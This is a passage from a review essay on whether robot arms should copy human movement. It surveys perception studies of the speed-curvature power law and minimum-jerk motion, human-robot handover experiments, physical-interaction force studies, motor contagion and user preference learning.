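The third premise of the argument for copying human movement is that people find it natural. Most of the evidence on this comes from dots, drawn hands and animated bodies on screens, where researchers can change one property of a movement and hold the rest fixed. Observers notice large departures from human movement, such as a hand that moves at constant speed, but they are much less clear about whether a perfectly smooth movement looks better than a slightly rough one.

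### A changing speed that looks constant

The best-known result is an illusion that Viviani and Stucchi (1992) report in *Biological Movements Look Uniform*. They asked people to adjust a dot travelling along a curved path until its speed looked constant. People chose dots that slowed down in the bends roughly as the speed-curvature power law predicts for a drawing hand, even though the speed varied by more than 200%. Dots that moved at constant speed looked strongly uneven, and seeing true constant speed did not remove the illusion. Desperati and Stucchi (1995), in *Visual tuning to kinematics of biological motion*, found that the illusion hardly depends on whether the eyes follow the dot.

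Movement can look uniform without looking natural, as a conveyor belt's does, but other researchers have asked about naturalness directly. Fourie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Motor Control Adherence to the Two-thirds Power Law Differs in Autistic Development*, cite two studies in which people judged dots moving according to the power law to be natural, even with no human figure on the screen.

The exponent that looks uniform is not always one-third, though. Dayan, Inzelberg and Flash (2012), in *Altered Perceptual Sensitivity to Kinematic Invariants in Parkinson's Disease*, repeated the adjustment task with three shapes of ellipse and three durations. Their ten healthy participants, aged about 60 on average, chose these exponents:

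| Time for one circuit | Narrow ellipse | Medium ellipse | Nearly round ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 3.85 s | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 6.8 s | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Only the fast, narrow ellipse gave an exponent of one-third. The cup described earlier, which goes round an ellipse in four seconds, is closest to the middle of the table. An exponent of one-third would make it move twice as fast along the sides as round the ends, while 0.18 would make it only about 1.45 times as fast. The exponent varies similarly when people draw, so an engineer should probably take it from movements of similar shape and pace instead of using the textbook value.

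### Human movement or ordinary physics

Viviani and Stucchi took the illusion as evidence that the system people use to move also shapes how they see movement. *Implied Dynamics Biases the Visual Perception of Velocity* (La Scaleia, Zago and colleagues, 2014) tested a rival explanation, that people expect objects to obey familiar physical laws and overlook changes of speed that fit them.

Twelve people watched a dot swing back and forth along an arc, as if on an invisible pendulum. They stepped through 21 speed profiles until the dot seemed to move at constant speed. Their choices clustered around the profile of a real pendulum, whose speed changes by more than 150% in each swing. The power law can't explain this, because an arc of a circle has the same curvature everywhere and the law therefore predicts constant speed. People chose more consistently when the imaginary pendulum hung downwards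 than when it pointed sideways or upwards, which suggests they were drawing on their experience of gravity.

The team then removed the cues that suggested a pendulum. When the dot swept along the arc in one direction only, people still chose something close to the pendulum profile on average, but their choices varied much more. When it moved in one direction along a straight line, the illusion nearly disappeared, and people typically chose something close to true constant speed.

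These results don't refute the motor explanation for ellipses, and a swinging arm is rather like a pendulum. A third possibility is that some of the sensitivity is innate. Fourie and colleagues cite evidence that four-day-old babies can tell power-law motion from constant speed. In *Visual Perception of Elliptic movements in 7- to-11-year-old children*, Bidet-Ildei, Méary and Orliaguet (2006) mention that chicks reared in darkness preferred a hen's movement to rigid or random motion the first time they saw it. The chicks responded in much the same way to a cat's movement, which they could hardly have learned from moving their own bodies.

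The cause of the illusion affects which movements it applies to, though a roboticist can use the illusion without knowing the cause. La Scaleia and colleagues found almost no illusion for movement in one direction along a straight line, which is how a cup crosses a clear table. A cup that follows the minimum-jerk speed profile will therefore probably look as if it speeds up and slows down. It may still look natural, but experiments that test whether speed looks uniform can't establish whether the movement looks natural.

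### Minimum jerk against constant speed

In *Reduced sensitivity to minimum-jerk biological motion in autism spectrum conditions*, Cook, Saygin and colleagues (2009) studied how people judge the naturalness of a straight movement. On each trial, participants saw two animations of a hand moving up and down and picked the less natural one. Each animation's speed profile blended minimum jerk and constant speed. One blend always contained 15% constant speed. The other started at 95%, and the computer reduced this as participants answered correctly, until they could no longer reliably tell the two apart.

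The 16 non-autistic adults could pick out the less natural animation until its share of constant speed fell to about 29%. With the same blends, the cup on its two-second trip would reach a peak speed of 0.32 m/s in the less natural version and 0.35 m/s in the more natural one, and it would set off with a slightly bigger jolt in the less natural version. So people seem fairly sensitive to the shape of a speed profile. They were less sensitive, with a threshold of 48%, when the animation showed a tennis ball instead of a hand and blended natural falling with constant speed.

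This is good evidence that minimum jerk looks more natural than constant speed, but constant speed is a weak comparison because it requires the hand to start and reverse instantly, which no real arm can do. A trapezoidal speed profile, common in industrial robots, would have been a harder and more useful test. The team also dropped a third of its 48 participants because their answers didn't produce a usable threshold, and some of those people may not have found constant speed less natural.

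### How much roughness looks natural

Hirose and colleagues found that the people they recorded moved less smoothly than the minimum-jerk model predicts. They also ran the most direct test of whether observers care about the difference.

They animated a robotic-looking hand whose index finger closed by about 65 degrees in 0.4 seconds. One version followed the minimum-jerk trajectory exactly. To make eight more, they added random, gradual wobbles that were larger in each successive version. The wobbles faded to nothing at the start and end of the movement, so every version began and finished in the same position. They labeled the versions from 0 (perfectly smooth) to 4.0 in steps of 0.5. Version 0.5 had about as much jerk as the human recordings.

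Twenty-two people watched the animations two at a time, side by side on a laptop, and chose the "most natural" of each pair. The nine versions made 36 pairs, and each pair appeared twice with the sides swapped, so each person made 72 choices. Version 0.5 ranked first and the perfectly smooth version second. Beyond 0.5, versions with more jerk generally ranked lower.

To test whether observers really liked the smooth version less, the team compared three descriptions of the results: preference rises steadily as jerk falls, levels off at low jerk, or peaks and then drops as movement becomes too smooth. The second and third descriptions fitted the data better than the first, by factors of roughly 8 and 6, which is moderate evidence. The team could not tell whether preference levelled off or dropped. The laptop experiment therefore suggests that perfect smoothness brings no extra benefit, but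 it doesn't establish that it looks worse.

Nine other people then made the same choices in virtual reality, where they could move and turn the robot hands as if they were their own. Their preference for some roughness was stronger. Version 1.0 ranked first, people almost never chose versions from 2.5 upwards, and the analysis strongly favoured a model in which preference peaks and then drops. That analysis is hard to weigh because the paper describes the difference between the straight line and the levelling-off line as negligible, while its table puts it at more than a million to one. Version 1.0 was also rougher than the human level, although the team couldn't establish that people preferred it to the versions next to it. If the result is real, people may not find the most humanlike movement the most natural for this hand.

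In both experiments, the team generated only one wobble for each level of roughness, so people who favoured version 0.5 or 1.0 may have liked that particular wobble rather than its level of roughness. Several random examples at each level would have separated the two explanations. The animation also showed one joint making a very quick movement, which is very different from an arm carrying coffee for two seconds.

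### From paired choices to a default

Hirose and colleagues ranked the animations with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard way to turn paired choices into a scale. It gives each version $i$ a strength $p_i$ and assumes that people choose $i$ over $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A version with a strength of 0.2 should beat one with a strength of 0.1 in two choices out of three. The analysis finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable.

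This is closely related to the prior over movements introduced at the start. If strength depends on a cost $C$ by the same exponential rule, so that $p_i \propto e^{-\lambda C_i}$, then

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(C_j - C_i)}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, people should choose a movement with a cost of 3 over one with a cost of 4 about 73% of the time. Paired choices can therefore test whether a cost function ranks movements as observers do. Observers did not prefer the minimum-jerk version in either experiment, but they should have preferred it in both if jerk were the right cost for naturalness.

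Another reason to expect the minimum-cost movement to look slightly odd, even if the cost describes people perfectly, is that people rarely make it. It is the single most probable movement, but slightly rough movements are so numerous that together they are far more probable. Suppose a movement can wobble in ten independent ways, and each wobble adds its squared size to the cost. Movements drawn from the prior then have an average cost $10/(2\lambda)$ above the minimum, or 5 above it with $\lambda = 1$. A typical human movement is one of these draws, so an observer used to watching people has rarely if ever seen the minimum itself.

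A robot could imitate this by drawing a movement at random from the prior, or by aiming for a typical human amount of jerk. That might suit a wave or a gesture. With a full cup, the robot would be adding wobble on purpose and bringing the coffee closer to spilling, and the laptop experiment couldn't establish that this would look more natural. The minimum-jerk movement still seems the better default for carrying coffee.

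Jerk is also a rather crude measure of how natural a whole body looks. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) describes more than 52,000 human preferences between pairs of computer-generated animations of people. Choosing the animation with less jerk matched the human choice about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on such choices matched the human choice 85% of the time, or 81% on animations from a different generator. Human judgement was consistent, since ten annotators agreed unanimously on 82% of a set of test questions. The 65% may overstate how well jerk predicts judgements of naturalness, because annotators were told to reject jittery clips.

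A measure that also penalises too little jerk may match observers' judgements better. *DisCoRD* (2024) compares animations with recordings of real people. Observers' rankings of naturalness correlated at 0.48 with an error measure based on differences in jerk, but at only 0.18 with error in position. In *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026), however, one system came closer than another to the jerk of recorded gestures, but viewers rated it no more natural.

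### How far the pace can stray

Observers tolerate changes in overall pace much more than changes in the shape of a speed profile. In *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies*, Kobayashi and Motoyoshi (2019) had ten people find the fastest and slowest playback speeds at which 22 short films still looked natural. For most films, the speed could be wrong by as much as a factor of two. The range of natural-looking speeds was narrower for films of moving bodies or falling objects, such as people walking, juggling or cooking.

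If two seconds is the natural duration for the cup's trip, a twofold tolerance would let anything from one second to four look natural. The person waiting for the coffee might care a lot about where in that range the trip falls, and at one second the coffee comes close to the rim. The range for a robot could be narrower if people see its arm as a body. It could also be wide, because viewers can often find an explanation for an odd speed. Kobayashi and Motoyoshi suggest that a fountain at the wrong speed may look like a thicker or thinner liquid. Similarly, a slow robot may look like one with weak motors.

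Small changes in pace are hard to spot, even in films of people moving. *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match* describes groups of 25 people watching ten minutes of football at speeds from 12% too slow to 12% too fast. According to *Time and video speed perception*, viewers had difficulty recognising the changes. People may also slightly misjudge the right speed. In *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, observers tended to find films too slow at their true speed, underestimating it by 13% overall. If this bias extends from films to real objects, a robot that matched human pace exactly might look a little sluggish.

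Pace does follow a human pattern when people can set it themselves. Bidet-Ildei and colleagues asked 45 children and 15 adults to adjust the speed of a dot moving around an ellipse to the one they preferred. When the ellipse was 18 times as long, the children let the dot take only about three times as long to go round. This relation was close to the one found when children draw ellipses. It implies that doubling the distance makes the preferred duration about a third longer, compared with 26% in the duration formula given earlier. Using that formula to scale a known duration to a new distance may therefore give a pace that looks about right to an observer.

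How natural a movement looks also depends on what people have just seen. Mather, Sharman and Parsons (2017), in *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, showed people 30 seconds of slow-motion walking or running. Afterwards, films at normal speed looked too fast and had to be slowed down to look natural. Fast-forward films had the opposite effect. Each experiment had only five participants, and the experimenters did not test how long the effect lasted. Still, someone who lives with a slow robot might come to see its pace as normal, in which case their first-day rating would be a poor guide to how natural the robot looks to them months later.

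### Different observers

In their 2009 experiment with the moving hand, Cook and colleagues also tested 16 autistic adults, who needed about 40% constant speed in the blend before they could reliably identify it as less natural, compared with 29% for the non-autistic group. The groups did not differ significantly on the falling ball, so the autistic participants weren't just generally worse at the task.

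People's own movements may partly shape which movements they see as natural. Cook, Blakemore and Press (2013), in *Atypical basic movement kinematics in autism spectrum conditions*, recorded 14 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults sweeping an arm from side to side. The autistic group's movements had about 1.7 times as much jerk. Most of the autistic participants then judged single animations of a hand as natural or unnatural. Those whose own movements were more atypical tended to call the hand's movement natural only when its profile was closer to pure minimum jerk. The correlation was 0.61 for the hand, and there was no such relation for animations of a ball. Only 11 people provided usable data, but the result fits the idea that people learn what movement looks like partly by watching themselves.

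Dayan and colleagues found that 12 patients with Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slower and less smooth, chose ellipses closer to constant speed than healthy participants did. The patients, all on their usual medication, also varied more in their choices. For the medium ellipse at 3.85 seconds, their average exponent was 0.11, against 0.18 for the healthy group. A cup whose motion looked uniform to the patients would move about 1.25 times as fast along the sides as around the ends, compared with 1.45 times for the healthy group.

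That difference is probably too small to justify a separate default for each diagnosis, especially as people within each group also differ. But it is a reason not to define natural movement by one population's average, because people with movement disorders are among those who could gain most from a robot that fetches things. A robot could start from the average and let each person adjust it.

### What a judgement of naturalness measures

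Participants in these experiments answered different questions. Viviani and Stucchi asked when speed looked uniform, and Bidet-Ildei and colleagues asked which speed people preferred. The annotators of whole-body animations made a single choice of the clip that was most natural, most pleasing and free of errors. Hirose and colleagues asked only about naturalness, but they didn't define it or ask afterwards what people had meant by it. They suspect that some participants took jerky motion to be natural, which would make sense for anyone thinking about how robots usually move.

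If "natural" means *unforced*, judgements of stiffness may be a closer measure of it. West, Huber and Hogan (2022), in *Role of path information in visual perception of joint stiffness*, showed people a simulated arm and asked how stiff it looked. When the path stayed the same, the arm looked less stiff with its original timing than with altered timing. When the path changed with the simulated stiffness, people could still tell which arms were stiffer, even with altered timing. A robot with perfect timing might therefore still look stiff if its joints move along an awkward path, and the power law can't be used to choose a better path because it only applies to a path that has already been chosen.

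A high naturalness rating also shows only that a movement matches what the observer expects, and expected movements can be less noticeable. In *Enhanced discriminability for nonbiological motion* (2016), people found a moving target harder to discriminate the more natural it looked. Someone reading at the table might welcome a robot arm that doesn't attract their attention, or might prefer to notice it coming.

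Paired choices only rank the options offered, so the preferred movement may still look mechanical and the rejected one may be acceptable. The participants in these experiments also were not waiting for anything, and nothing was coming towards them.

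## Whether people respond better to robots that move this way

In experiments with real robots, people mostly respond better to smooth, humanlike motion than to mechanical motion. They reach sooner for an object the robot is handing them, find the handover more comfortable, or push less against the robot while holding on to it. But people hardly notice the difference between one smooth, humanlike movement and another, and the robot's body sometimes matters more than how it moves.

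### Smooth handovers and mechanical ones

In *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks* (Huber, Rickert and colleagues, 2008), a two-armed robot with an animatronic head handed six small wooden cubes, one at a time, to each of 12 students. In one condition, the gripper followed a minimum-jerk trajectory in a straight line. In the other, each joint of the arm followed a trapezoidal speed profile, so the gripper moved along a curve. Both movements lasted about 1.2 seconds, the duration the team had measured in handovers between people.

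The team defined reaction time as the gap between when the gripper moved fastest and when the person's hand did. It averaged 0.39 seconds with minimum jerk and 0.50 seconds with the trapezoidal profile. With minimum jerk, people also reacted faster over the first three handovers, and on average they reacted about as fast as people do to each other. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they felt safer with the minimum-jerk movement, but they did not rate it as more humanlike.

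So people can respond better to a humanlike movement without recognising it as humanlike. This is a difficulty for the proposal, which relies on judgements of naturalness. Here, people seem to have felt safer for some other reason.

One possible reason is that they could tell sooner where the cube was going. In *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues (2013) model a receiver who watches the giver's hand, gathers evidence about where the handover will happen, and combines it with expectations from earlier handovers. A gripper on a straight path heads for the handover point from the start, while one on a curved path heads elsewhere for part of the way. If this explanation is right, the benefit came from the straight path, not the smooth timing.

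The experiment can't separate the two, because the movements differed in several ways. The trapezoidal movement reached a higher peak speed (1.46 m/s compared with 0.97). It also made the arm oscillate, and the team had to delay the release of the cube by about half a second to avoid dropping it. Some of the gap could also come from measuring reaction time from the moment the gripper reaches its peak speed. If that moment comes a tenth of a second earlier in one movement, a person who sets off at the same time in both will appear a tenth of a second slower in that one. The analysis covers only eight of the 12 students. The team left out one because of sensor faults and three because they slowed down and sped up again on the way to the cube, although that hesitation might itself have been a response to the robot.

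Huber, Lenz and colleagues ran a follow-up with an industrial arm beside a conveyor belt, reported in *Human Preferences in Industrial Human-Robot Interactions*. People again reacted faster with minimum jerk, in 0.69 seconds compared with 0.86. The peak speeds were nearly the same this time, so peak speed can't explain the difference, but the paths still differed. People rated the two movements about equally safe and humanlike, and stood or sat at the same distance from the handover point with both.

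People reacted at least 0.3 seconds more slowly to the industrial arm than to the humanoid robot with the same speed profile, a difference roughly two or three times the effect of changing the profile. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in layout, but someone who wants quicker handovers might gain more by rearranging the robot than by refining its trajectory.

### One smooth movement against another

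Huber, Radrich and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation of a novel biologically inspired Trajectory Generator in Human-Robot Interaction*, added the decoupled minimum-jerk model, with its curved path. Thirty people received cubes from the humanoid robot in all three ways, with the same duration each time, and rated each from 1 to 8:

| Average rating | Trapezoidal | Minimum jerk | Decoupled minimum jerk |
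|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction was comfortable | 5.87 | 6.60 | 6.50 |
| The robot moved in a humanlike way | 4.93 | 5.43 | 5.67 |
| I felt secure | 7.27 | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Only the ratings for comfort differed significantly. People found the two smooth movements about equally comfortable, and both more comfortable than the trapezoidal one, though they thought the decoupled version started more abruptly than plain minimum jerk. As before, the trapezoidal profile made the arm vibrate visibly, so people may have been reacting to the vibration and not to the profile itself.

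These data are also relevant to the premise that people want what they judge natural. For each of the three movements, people who rated it as more humanlike tended to find it more comfortable, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.67. The team takes this as evidence that humanlike movement makes people comfortable. But the same correlation would appear if some people gave higher ratings in general. A better test would be whether each person was most comfortable with the movement they found most humanlike.

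Calvert and colleagues compared four smooth movements and found no significant differences in how people responded. Thirty-two people each took three objects from a robot arm with each of four trajectories: minimum jerk, the decoupled version, the ellipse fitted to human handovers, and a decoupled version tilted into the same plane as the ellipse. After each trajectory they answered ten questions on a seven-point scale, including how safe they felt, how natural the motion was and how much they trusted the robot. Neither the ten ratings nor three measures of when people reached for and took the object differed significantly between trajectories. The average rating for naturalness ranged only from 5.25 to 5.38. Many participants said they couldn't see any difference.

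This doesn't contradict the earlier results, since people in the 2009 experiment didn't find one smooth movement more comfortable than the other either. The experiments that found clear effects included a mechanical movement for comparison, and this one didn't.

The robot was also much slower than people, taking four seconds where they take about 1.2. Slowing a minimum-jerk movement by that much over the same distance divides its peak acceleration by 11 and its integrated squared jerk by about 410, so all four movements were very gentle. On average, people began to reach about 4.2 seconds after the robot set off, roughly when it arrived. Someone who waits for the gripper to stop gains nothing from a trajectory that makes its destination obvious early. Differences might appear in quicker handovers, and Calvert and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment at other speeds.

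The experiment may have missed a real difference, because ratings for safety were already around 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. But the largest gap between trajectories on any of the ten questions was about a third of a point, so any missed effect is probably small.

Chan and colleagues found that the ellipse fits human handovers better than the minimum-jerk models do. The closer fit made no detectable difference to the people taking the objects, so an engineer choosing a default can probably decide between such formulas on practical grounds, such as whether a formula has a cost function or its path clears a laptop.

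### When people notice how an arm moves

In *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover*, Rasch, Wachsmuth and König (2018) copied the way people's shoulder and elbow angles change as they hand something over, since copying the path of the hand doesn't make the rest of the arm move like a human's. They compared this movement with one that took each joint directly from its starting angle to its final one, and ran both movements on a humanoid robot called Pepper and on a small five-joint industrial arm.

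Fifteen people first watched both movements on both robots, knowing only that the robot was meant to hand them an object. On the humanoid, two-thirds noticed no difference, and the average rating of the difference was 1.6. On the industrial arm, the difference was obvious, with an average rating of 4.3.

The researchers then asked people to watch the shoulder and elbow and decide which movement looked more human, without explaining what the difference was. The average rose to 4.0 for the humanoid but didn't change for the industrial arm. Ten other people got the same instructions but saw only the direct movement, repeated. They still reported almost no difference, so the first group was probably noticing a real difference between the movements.

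Once they were looking for it, 13 of the 15 people chose the movement based on people as more humanlike on the humanoid robot, and 10 of the 15 did so on the industrial arm. They also felt somewhat safer with this movement on the industrial arm, rating it 3.8 compared with 3.3 for the other. On the humanoid, the ratings of 4.4 and 4.3 were not significantly different. As in the handovers with cubes, the robot mattered more than the movement, because people felt safer with the humanoid whichever way it moved.

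Participants may also have preferred a particular gesture rather than human movement in general. Some people stretch out the elbow at the end of a handover and others don't. Rasch and colleagues used the version with the stretch because it made the difference easier to see, and five participants mentioned the stretch when explaining their choice. Participants were also asked about safety after being told to look for human likeness, which might have influenced their answers.

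Someone who takes a coffee from a robot while reading is unlikely to watch how its elbow moves. They could still benefit from better movement without noticing it, as the reaction times with the cubes suggest, but their ratings of the movement might not show the benefit.

### Pauses, speed and what people infer from them

Zhou and colleagues showed online viewers a small robot arm carrying a cup from a table to the point where a person would take it. They kept the arm's path fixed and changed only its timing. To avoid suggesting answers, they first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words and to guess what was in the cup. Many called the robot smooth or jerky, and many called it careful or hesitant. The team turned the common themes into five rating scales.

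Forty people then rated a slow and a fast version, each with and without a pause. The pause strongly lowered ratings of naturalness and made the robot seem less competent and confident. Overall speed had no significant effect on naturalness, but viewers thought the faster robot was more confident and its cup was lighter. The pause made no difference to how heavy the cup seemed.

If these results apply to the coffee example, a robot that takes four seconds instead of two might look just as natural, but its user may think that the cup is heavier or that the robot is less sure of itself. The results also suggest that when cleaning up movements a robot has learned from its operators, removing their hesitations would probably do more to make the robot look natural than speeding everything up. The team tested only two speeds, though, and suspects that more extreme ones would look less natural.

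In a second experiment, another 40 people rated movements that changed speed once or twice. Movements that started fast and then slowed down looked more natural than any of the other three patterns, including slow-fast-slow. This is a little surprising, because slow-fast-slow is closest to the symmetric, bell-shaped speed curve of the minimum-jerk model. The patterns were only rough versions of such curves, though, so the result doesn't show that minimum-jerk movement looks unnatural.

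Huber and colleagues (2009) recorded 16 pairs of people handing over objects and found that the giver's hand speeds up steeply and slows down gradually, while the receiver's hand moves more symmetrically. They suggest that the giver's slow approach helps the receiver judge where to reach. A robot handing over a coffee might therefore do better with a longer slowdown than a minimum-jerk movement has.

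### A formula for naturalness

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict the naturalness ratings with the cost function introduced at the start, duration plus squared jerk ($C = kT + \sum_i \lVert J_i \rVert^2$). The model works in three steps:

1. The observer expects a robot to favour timings with a low cost, by the exponential rule with strength $\lambda$ described earlier.
2. The observer doesn't know $k$, the weight on duration, and considers two possible values. The higher one stands for natural motion and the lower one for unnatural motion.
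3. After seeing the movement, the observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable the higher value is. That probability is the model's prediction of how natural the movement looks.

The team chose the two values of $k$ and the value of $\lambda$ that made the model's predictions best match the ratings. Those predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the average ratings of eight timings. When the team fitted the same model to random numbers, the correlation averaged only 0.29, so the good fit isn't just a result of having three adjustable values.

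But the formula as written has a problem. The observer compares two values of $k$ for the same movement, and the jerk is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

$$\frac{P(k_{\text{high}} \mid \text{timing})}{P(k_{\text{low}} \mid \text{timing})} = A\,e^{-\lambda(k_{\text{high}} - k_{\text{low}})T}$$

Here $A$ is the same for every timing of a given path, so the model, taken literally, predicts naturalness from duration alone. It could not explain why pauses look unnatural, because the versions with a pause lasted as long as those without. The calculation behind the 0.90 presumably differed from the printed formula.

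A robot designer would be more likely to assume that a movement looks natural when its cost is low. That version does penalise pauses, since stopping and starting again adds jerk, but the correlation of 0.90 doesn't measure how well it would fit. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model can match ratings of existing movements and still produce poor movements when a robot uses it to choose its timing. They had not yet tried using their model this way.

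### Holding on to a moving robot

In some tasks, a person holds on to the robot or helps it carry an object, such as a table. If the robot speeds up or slows down unexpectedly, it pulls on the person's arm, and researchers can measure the forces directly.

In *Velocity-Curvature Patterns Limit Human–Robot Physical Interaction* (Maurice, Huber and colleagues, 2018), people held the end of a robot arm as it traced an ellipse. They exerted more unwanted force when the robot did not follow the speed-curvature power law. With extensive practice and better feedback they reduced the force, but never below the level they produced when the robot followed the law.

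Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026), in *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, investigated why. Their robot went round an ellipse 30 cm long and 10 cm wide every three seconds, in one of three ways:

- **Following the power law**, with an exponent of one-third. On this ellipse the radius of curvature varies 27-fold, so the robot moved three times as fast along the sides as round the ends.
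- **At constant speed.**
- **Exaggerating the law**, with an exponent of two-thirds, which made the robot nine times as fast along the sides.

Eighteen blindfolded people held the handle and tried to follow it without pushing or dragging. They exerted the least force when the robot followed the power law. The forces were typically only one or two newtons, about the weight of an apple, but people can feel much smaller forces, and the researchers think the constant variation might be distracting. Reversing the robot's direction made little difference.

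In a second experiment, 41 people practised with one of the three patterns for about an hour a day on three days. Some of them could see a cursor that turned red when they pushed too hard. These people got better at following the constant and exaggerated patterns, while those without the cursor didn't improve significantly from day to day. Nobody improved over the three days with the power-law pattern, perhaps because they were already doing about as well as they could. Edraki and colleagues also checked that people kept a firm grip. The 2018 experiment had no such check, so some of its participants may have reduced the force just by loosening their grip.

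Part of the explanation may be the force needed to move the arm along with the robot. Going round the tight ends of this ellipse at constant speed requires a sideways acceleration of about 3 m/s², compared with about 0.7 under the power law. For a 3 kg mass, which the researchers take as roughly that of an arm, this means a force of about 9 newtons instead of 2. To follow the robot without pulling on it, people have to supply this force with their own muscles at the right moment. In extra trials with two people, the forces on the handle resembled those from a 3 kg weight when the robot broke the power law, but not when it followed the law. So people seem to find it hard to compensate for their arm's inertia when the robot moves in an unfamiliar way.

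Maurice and colleagues describe the power law as a "strong preference in guided movements", but the forces are more direct evidence of what people can follow easily than of what they prefer. When two partners carry a table, they probably want movements that are easy to follow, so the forces are good evidence for using the law there. They are much weaker evidence for using it when the robot hands over the coffee, because the person and the robot both hold the cup only for a moment, and the robot should have almost stopped by then.

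Some tasks also need a pattern different from the human one. Edraki and colleagues mention sanding and painting, where slowing in the bends would make the surface uneven. They recommend training people with visual feedback in such cases and following the human pattern when feedback isn't available.

### Copying a robot without meaning to

People tend to copy features of movements they have just seen, an effect called *motor contagion*. When a robot's movement causes this effect, some researchers take it as a sign that the observer's brain processes the movement as it would a person's.

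In *Motor Contagion during Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction* (Bisio, Sciutti and colleagues, 2014), 14 people watched iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, move its hand 20 cm and then made a similar movement themselves. When iCub reproduced a person's speed profile, people moved about 2.4 cm/s faster for every 10 cm/s increase in the robot's speed. When it accelerated quickly and then held a nearly constant speed, the increase was only 0.6 cm/s and was not significant. The robot's average speed also differed between the two conditions, which may have contributed to the difference in people's responses.

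People's response to a robot can depend on how its joints are arranged, even when it moves with a human speed profile. In *Moving Just Like You*, Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues (2012) asked people to swing an arm up and down or from side to side while watching a video of someone moving at right angles to them. Watching the video made their movements less accurate. A humanoid robot with a minimum-jerk profile had the same effect, but an industrial arm with that profile had no detectable effect. The effect appeared when the team rotated the video by 90 degrees, so that the industrial arm's joints lined up like those of a human arm.

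Vasalya, Ganesh and Kheddar (2018), in *More than just co-workers*, looked for contagion in a setting closer to a workplace. Their 42 participants tapped two circles in turn while a humanoid robot, HRP-2Kai, did the same opposite them. People's pace shifted slightly towards the robot's, but only when the robot replayed recorded human movements and people could see its head and torso. If the robot took a second longer between taps, the typical participant took less than 0.02 seconds longer. Participants' accuracy didn't change. The team recruited seven more people after the first 35 gave mixed results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

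These experiments suggest that a robot's speed profile and body shape affect how people move. They don't show that people like the movements they copy, since someone might match a slow robot's pace while finding it irritating.

### Which differences matter

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, humanoid robot, 8 people analysed | Minimum jerk and trapezoidal | Reaction time, ratings | 0.39 s and 0.50 s; minimum jerk felt safer but no more humanlike |
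| Huber and colleagues, industrial arm | Minimum jerk and trapezoidal | Reaction time, ratings | 0.69 s and 0.86 s; no difference in ratings |
| Huber and colleagues, three movements, 30 people | Two minimum-jerk versions and trapezoidal | Ratings | Both smooth versions more comfortable; no difference in security or human likeness |
| Calvert and colleagues, 32 people | Four smooth trajectories | Ten ratings, three timings | No significant differences |
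| Rasch and colleagues, 25 people | Human joint movements and direct joint movements | Noticing, ratings | Obvious on the industrial arm; mostly unnoticed on the humanoid until people looked for it |
| Zhou and colleagues, 40 people in each experiment | Pauses, speeds and changes of speed | Ratings of videos | Pauses looked unnatural; speed affected apparent confidence and weight |
| Maurice and colleagues | Power law and other speed patterns | Unwanted force | Practice never brought the force below the power-law level |
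| Edraki and colleagues, 18 and 41 people | Power law, constant speed and exaggerated law | Unwanted force | Lowest under the power law; people adapted to the others only with visual feedback |
| Bisio and colleagues, 14 people watching the robot | Human profile and nearly constant speed | Copying of speed | Copying only with the human profile |
| Kupferberg and colleagues, 22 people | Arm joints arranged as in a human or not, both minimum jerk | Disturbance of people's own movement | Disturbance only with the human arrangement |
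| Vasalya and colleagues, 42 people | Recorded human movement and artificial movement | Copying of pace | Very small effect, only with recorded human movement and a visible body |

The clearest benefits appear in experiments that compare humanlike motion with motion that has an obvious fault, such as vibration, a pause, or constant speed round a tight bend. These experiments show that people respond badly to those faults. They are much weaker evidence that people respond well to human movement in particular, because people might respond just as well to a smooth movement that no person would make.

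To find out, researchers could round off the corners of a trapezoidal profile so that the arm no longer vibrates, and compare it with a minimum-jerk profile that has the same path, duration and peak speed. Vasalya and colleagues gave their robot a rounded trapezoidal profile in one condition, and people didn't copy its pace, but the experiment didn't test whether they minded it. If people were equally happy with both, minimum jerk would still be a sensible default for carrying coffee because it is an easy way to avoid jolts, but its resemblance to human movement would be incidental.

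## When people want a robot to move differently from themselves

People mostly don't want a robot to move as they do. When they can choose, they tend to pick arms that move more smoothly than they do and cars that drive more cautiously. This doesn't refute the fourth premise, that people want a robot to move in ways they judge *natural*. But the premise is hard to test, since people also seem to call a movement natural, or their own, because they like it.

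### Smoother than the demonstration

Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera (2026) let people show a robot arm how to do household tasks and then choose how the arm should do them. The publisher's announcement, ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, describes the procedure:

1. A person demonstrates a task, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher.
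2. The robot performs the task, and over several rounds it estimates how the person would like it done.
3. The person demonstrates another task, such as closing the dishwasher.
4. The robot starts from the preference it has already learned and adjusts it again.

The options came from a *Pareto front*, the set of movements that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. A simplified version with two objectives shows how this works:

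$$C = (1-\alpha)\,(\text{distance from the demonstration}) + \alpha\,(\text{jerk})$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 0, the robot copies the demonstration, including its wobbles. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the robot keeps little more than the demonstration's end points and duration, and its movement approaches the minimum-jerk trajectory. Each value in between gives one movement on the front, so the movement a person picks shows how much smoothness matters to them.

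A study with 10 people tested whether such options made sense to users. Another 20 people then explored a wider range of options for several tasks. They wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves, though how smoothly differed significantly between tasks. Preferences also differed between people, and the team found no overall preference for humanlike motion.

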